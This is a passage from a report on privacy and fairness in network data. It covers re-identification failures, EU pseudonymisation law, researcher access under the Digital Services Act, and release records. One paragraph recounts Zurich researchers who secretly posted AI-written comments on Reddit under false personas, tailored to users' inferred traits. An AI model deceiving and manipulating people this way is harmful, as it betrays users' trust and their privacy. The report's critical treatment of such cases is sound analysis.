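Zhong and colleagues' remedy, FairDefense, randomly changes links at each training step, always starting from the original network so that the changes don't build up. This makes the groups' densities more alike. Flipping each pair between linked and unlinked with probability 10%, for example, shrinks the difference in density by 20%. FairDefense reduced the inequality more than four other defences did, and balanced protection and accuracy better.

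Correcting bias can affect leakage, though Surma and colleagues found that adversarial training had no significant overall effect. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* that corrected image classifiers resisted existing attacks better than uncorrected ones. But an attacker who could query both versions did better than before, because the correction had shifted the scores of people in the training data in a way that helped reveal their membership. The test used photographs of faces, not networks, but owners of network models should expect the same risk.

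### An order for the decisions

1. **Choose the fairness measure and settle the rules for the attribute.** *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reviewing legality, purpose, access, retention and anonymisation before collection. Knowing the measure first lets the holder collect only the attributes it needs.
2. **Audit and correct the bias before adding privacy noise**, under restricted access. Afterwards, the small groups may be impossible to measure.
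3. **Protect the corrected system.** The privacy budget must cover every use of the raw data, including the correction and any published audit figures. If someone later reweights the model using the raw links and doesn't count that use, the stated ε is false.
4. **Repeat the bias audit and run the attacks separately for each group.** Privacy methods that add random links can bring a gap back. *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* shows that an attacker can do this deliberately by adding links between groups.
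5. **Release one version and withdraw the old one**, so that nobody can compare the two. Then delete the attribute, or keep it apart from the system under the retention rule from the first step.

If the fourth step fails, the holder should return to the second step and try a different privacy method or a less detailed release. Adjusting the protected model until the bias figures look right would use the raw data again, and the attack results would no longer apply to the version people use.

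## Deciding who may collect, hold and share the data

After testing, protecting and correcting a dataset, its holder must still decide who may have it and on what terms. In several well-known failures, nobody had set a basic rule beforehand.

### Four failures and the missing rules

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 customers, for researchers to use. AOL had replaced usernames with numbers, but all of a customer's searches over three months had the same number. Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of *The New York Times* looked at user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people named Arnold. They found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it. AOL needed a rule requiring someone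 to try to identify people in a dataset before its release.

EU law requires Google to share its search data with competitors. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* reports a re-identification rate of 0.094% for this data, below the limit of 0.47% that the testers had set beforehand. Under some alternative assumptions, the risk exceeded the limit. The limit also took account of safeguards around the data, so it would not suit a file that anyone can download. In a file the size of AOL's, a rate of 0.094% would mean about 600 people re-identified.

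In 2008, a Harvard-led team released *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, a dataset of the Facebook profiles and friendships of about 1,700 students, an entire year group at one university. The team did not name the university and made recipients promise not to identify anyone. In *"But the data is already public"* (2010), Michael Zimmer describes how he identified the university as Harvard without opening the data. The public codebook gave the size of the class and listed subject names that few other universities used. Harvard students had also collected the profiles through their own accounts, which gave them access to pages that some classmates showed only to others at Harvard. The team withdrew the file. The project had no rule that the documentation must pass the same test as the data, or that collectors must respect the audience a person has chosen.

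In 2016, Emil Kirkegaard, a student in Denmark, and a colleague published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their usernames, ages, locations and answers to intimate questions. Kirkegaard told critics that the data were already public. His university said that he had not acted on its behalf, so no ethics committee had reviewed the project before the data were released. OkCupid got the file removed through a copyright complaint.

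The fourth case concerned the use of data rather than its release. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue with them, disclosed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. The AI accounts' personas included a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second model first inferred the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. An ethics committee had reviewed the project, but the university said the committee's advice was not binding. The researchers decided not to publish.

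### The argument from public availability

Kirkegaard's argument is worth taking seriously, because a researcher who copies a page anyone can read seems to reveal nothing new. A ban on copying would also hurt outside audits of feeds and rankings far more than it would hurt the platforms, because the audits depend on collected posts.

The argument that the data were already public is wrong in three of these cases. Only AOL and its customers could see the searches, some Harvard students had limited who could see their profiles, and many OkCupid answers were visible only to people who had logged in. The Reddit posts were open to everyone, but the harm came from what the researchers did with them. A user might mention a town in one thread, a job in another and an illness in a third, and a model that processes all three can combine details that a reader of any one thread would not see together.

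Copying also prevents people from withdrawing what they shared. Someone who deletes a dating profile after getting married can't delete it from 5,000 downloaded files. The argument for copying public data is much stronger for citations, because authors publish them for others to record and a database can list them without revealing anything further.

EU privacy law generally still applies to personal data that is publicly available. The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, states that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to web scraping whenever it involves collecting or storing personal data. The GDPR relaxes its ban on using sensitive data, such as sexual orientation, if the person has manifestly made it public. Whoever collects the data still needs a legal basis, and answers shown only to other users of a dating service are hard to call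 manifestly public.

Consent works badly for links because each link involves two people. If 60% of a network's members agree, and the holder keeps only links between two people who agreed, about 36% of the links remain (0.6 × 0.6). If 80% of one group agree and 40% of another, the file keeps 64% of the links inside the first group and 16% of those inside the second. Asking for consent can therefore skew the data toward the group that agrees more often. Keeping every link of anyone who agreed reduces this skew, but exposes friends who said no. Holders of large networks therefore usually rely on another legal basis, and owe people clear notice and a way to opt out.

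### When pseudonymous data are personal data in EU law

The GDPR covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time required and the technology available. The EU's Court of Justice excludes means that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate effort, if the real likelihood of identification is insignificant.

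The Court of Justice of the EU applied this test to coded data in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, without having told the writers that it would. The Court held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that a person's opinion necessarily relates to that person. It also held that coded data need not be personal data for everyone who holds them, because the coding may stop a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB still had to tell people who might receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected them, and the SRB could identify the writers. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The judgment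 concerned the law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the GDPR uses identical definitions.

The EDPB built this reasoning into its 2026 draft. Suppose a review site replaces its users' names with codes and shares the table with four different recipients:

| Recipient | Whose means count | Status of the table |
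|---|---|---|
| An agency working on the site's instructions | The site's | Personal, because the site can identify the users |
| A university with its own research aims | The university's | May be anonymous for the university; still personal for the site |
| A business partner that could hire an expert | The partner's, including the expert's | Personal if the expert could identify someone |
| Everyone, by open publication | Those of anyone likely to get a copy | Personal if any of them could identify even one user |

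If the university is likely to pass the table to somebody who can identify the users, the data become personal for the university too. The board does not treat a promise in a contract as a legal prohibition, so the holder can count it only as a supplement to technical barriers. If even one person in the table remains identifiable, the holder must treat the whole table as personal data, unless it handles that person's part separately.

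None of the guidance is settled law. The board adopted its pseudonymisation guidelines for consultation in January 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*) and had not finished them by early 2026. The consultation on the draft anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*). Separate draft guidelines on scientific research were open for comment until 25 June (Digital Watch, *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*).

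The European Commission tried to change the definition of personal data. Under its digital omnibus, a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025, whether data count as personal would have depended explicitly on the organisation holding them. Supporters wanted certainty, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the test should be whether that organisation can realistically identify someone. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected, and the Supervisor warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

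Member states sided with the objectors. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a compromise draft from February 2026 had already dropped the new definition. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position, which White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports keeps the current definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the position clarifies when someone counts as identifiable and exempts scientific research from some obligations. Talks between the Council and Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that work in Parliament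 had paused over a split in its largest party group. Data holders should therefore plan on the existing definition.

### What cheap re-identification does to the test

The easiest defence for a holder of reviews or forum posts used to be that identifying someone would take disproportionate effort, because few people would spend days identifying a stranger. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid for their agent, searching for every user in a file the size of Kirkegaard's would cost $70,000 to $280,000, which might deter a marketer. But the law protects each person in the file, and a jealous former partner would need to search for only one of them, which would cost a few dollars.

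Cheap AI agents also reduce the difference between recipients who have the skill to re-identify people and those who don't. In the EDPB's example, a business partner lacks this skill but could easily hire a specialist, so the specialist's technique counts among the partner's means. An AI agent gives nearly everyone access to such a specialist. A definition of personal data that depends on the holder's own abilities would therefore exempt fewer text datasets than its supporters hope.

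The argument that re-identification takes too much effort still holds where the missing information isn't public. An AI agent can't find online a code list that the Single Resolution Board keeps on its own servers, or the names of people who took part in a private survey. The European Data Protection Board similarly expects AI to save attackers the most time when they have to gather information from many public places. Free text is a hard case, because the comments sent to Deloitte might describe a writer's circumstances well enough for an agent to identify the writer without the code list.

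Anonymous data count as personal again if identification later becomes realistic, and whoever is still processing them is then accountable. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymity periodically. A holder who controls access can act on the result, but one who has already published the file can do little except stop distributing it.

### The position in the United States

The United States regulates privacy by sector and by state, and gives more weight to public availability. California's privacy law excludes much lawfully public information. It also excludes de-identified data if the business publicly commits not to re-identify them and contractually requires recipients to do the same. These commitments therefore matter more there than under the EDPB's draft. Federal research ethics rules exempt many studies of publicly available data from full review.

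US courts have recognised that scattered records can be private in practice. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that a man had a privacy interest in the FBI's compilation of his criminal record, even though its entries came from public records. Finding them all separately would have taken a diligent search of courthouses and police stations. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, and Lermen and colleagues conclude that it no longer holds for pseudonymous accounts online. The Court's reasoning is less affected by this change, because it treats compiling the records as a harm in itself.

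Platforms can still restrict collection through their terms. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the company hiQ probably did not break the main anti-hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data through two routes.

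Researchers apply to the company for data already visible on the platform. The European Commission (2025) requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and take only what they need to study systemic risks. Those risks include threats to fundamental rights, so an audit of whether a feed hides a minority's posts can qualify. Researchers at non-profit organisations may also apply.

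Researchers must be vetted to get data that outsiders can't see, such as which posts a recommender showed to whom. They apply through an EU portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Digital Services Act, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* adds that they must publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the company a reasoned request for the data. The company can ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets, and the two sides can go to mediation. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that researchers can lose access at any time if they break the terms.

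The coordinator also decides how researchers get the data. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the coordinator considers legal, organisational and technical conditions, and may allow a download in one case and require a secure computing environment in another. Access through the coordinator opened on 29 October 2025, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Researchers' access to platforms' data* (2025).

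Researchers' access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act has started slowly. By May 2026, 49 researchers had used it, mostly to study illegal content, advertising and AI risks, according to MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026). That month the Commission brought regulators and platforms together to get the first requests moving. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes waiting about 80 working days for a decision on its application for TikTok data. Before TikTok had to do anything, the Irish regulator faulted the application on five of seven points, including proof of researcher status, security arrangements and the justification for the data requested.

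Results on the public-data route vary by company. Tracking summarised on the research blog snurb.info shows that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters, and that some application forms require more than the law does. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* found stalled requests and poor-quality data in the first year. Approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing who applied, but such a wide gap between companies under one law suggests that they apply it differently. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier it had preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of the same duty.

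Researchers whom the Act doesn't cover depend on the platform's terms and prices. X ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, and *Wired* reported that packages offered to universities then started at $42,000 a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to follow popular posts. The Act doesn't cover small review sites, journals or conference platforms at all, so those who hold the data have to write their own access rules.

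### Five ways to share, and what each costs

| Form of access | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Cost in scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Nothing | Any attack, now or later | None; anyone can check the data |
| Licence that users accept before downloading | Misuse by people who keep promises | Anyone else, and copies passed on | Small |
| Application and contract | Unknown recipients | Leaks and misuse by approved recipients | The holder can refuse its critics |
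| Secure environment | Copying, and matching with outside files | Misuse by approved users; careless review of outputs | Few people can repeat an analysis |
| Queries only | Reading individual records | Combining many answers | Nobody finds errors they didn't think to ask about |

People who downloaded the Harvard file had to promise not to identify students, but the promise did not cover Zimmer, who had not needed to download it. If a contract names the recipients, the data holder at least knows whom to contact when something goes wrong.

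*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a secure environment in which researchers log in and analyse the data on the operator's computers. The operator records what they do and limits their computing power. It also blocks outside files, so an attacker can't bring in the second, named network that a matching attack needs. Every result must pass a review, called an airlock, before it can leave, and results that fail go back for revision.

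The reviewer has to compare each result with earlier ones, because two figures that look harmless separately can expose one person when subtracted. For example, subtracting the total salary of five engineers from the total for six gives the sixth engineer's salary. A trained model is harder to review than a table, because it may hold anything from a summary of the records to a copy of them. Recipients can copy a model file and the holder can't take it back, so a holder in doubt can keep the file and let people query the model instead.

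Restricting access to data can also hide errors in it. If a citation database answered only statistical queries, outsiders would not notice that it had merged two chemists named Wei Zhang, because the totals would look plausible. After the Harvard team withdrew its file, outsiders could no longer check the published findings against it. A platform that chooses its own auditors can pick those least likely to embarrass it.

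The best compromise for most sensitive networks is to restrict the records but make access decisions openly. The holder can publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let someone independent hear appeals. Article 40 sends requests through a regulator, which is slow but prevents a company from turning down a vetted researcher simply because it expects unfavourable findings. The holder can also publish code and a synthetic file, so that outsiders can find errors in the method and prepare their analysis before they apply for access. Open release makes sense when the links are public and the people in the data expect others to use them, as with citations.

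### A release record that someone can use

A release record is a short document that travels with the data. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, made the idea popular in machine learning. For relational data it needs seven entries. Here is one for an imaginary review site:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on how reviews affect small shops; no advertising and no attempts to identify reviewers |
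| Population | All 40,000 accounts with a review from 2021 to 2025, except deleted ones |
| Known skew | 71% of reviews concern shops in the capital; an eighth of the reviewers wrote half the reviews |
| Tests run | Matching of split accounts, October 2026: 2% found at 90% precision; comparison with other sites not tested |
| Access terms | Secure environment; decision within 30 days, with reasons |
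| Route for removal | Online form; the next half-yearly version leaves the person out |
| After a leak | A named officer closes access the same day and informs the regulator and the reviewers |

The entry on tests has to include what the test could have detected. Brännvall and colleagues ask testers to report this detection limit, along with the test's bias and uncertainty. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 people whose data trained a model, it will flag one by chance on average, and four or more about 2% of the time. A tester who sees three flags therefore can't tell whether the model exposed two people or none.

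The holder of a dataset needs to plan for removals before the first request arrives. If it publishes a new version whenever someone asks to be removed, anyone with both the old and new versions can see who left and what they had written. Removing people in batches, on fixed dates and together with other updates, makes them harder to pick out. The holder also needs a list of everyone who received the data, so that it can ask them to delete that person's records too.

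In a scenario from Brännvall and colleagues, a company tests its model for leaks, finds nothing significant and deletes the training data. Then one person withdraws consent. The earlier test provides little information about any single person, and the company can no longer compare the model with a version trained without that person's data. The company should decide beforehand how long to keep the training data for such checks, weighing the need for them against the risk of keeping the data.

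After a leak, the GDPR generally gives the holder 72 hours to notify the regulator, and requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The holder should also reassess any earlier release it called anonymous, since an attacker may be able to use the leaked file to identify people in it. If decisions depend on the data, as they did when the OpenReview leak exposed reviewers, the record should include who can freeze those decisions.

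The record itself can expose people, as the Harvard codebook did. In a small dataset, an entry such as "one reviewer from Iceland" is enough to identify someone. Before publication, someone who has not worked on the data should try to identify the source and the people in it from the record. The holder can keep any details that allow this in a restricted version for approved users.
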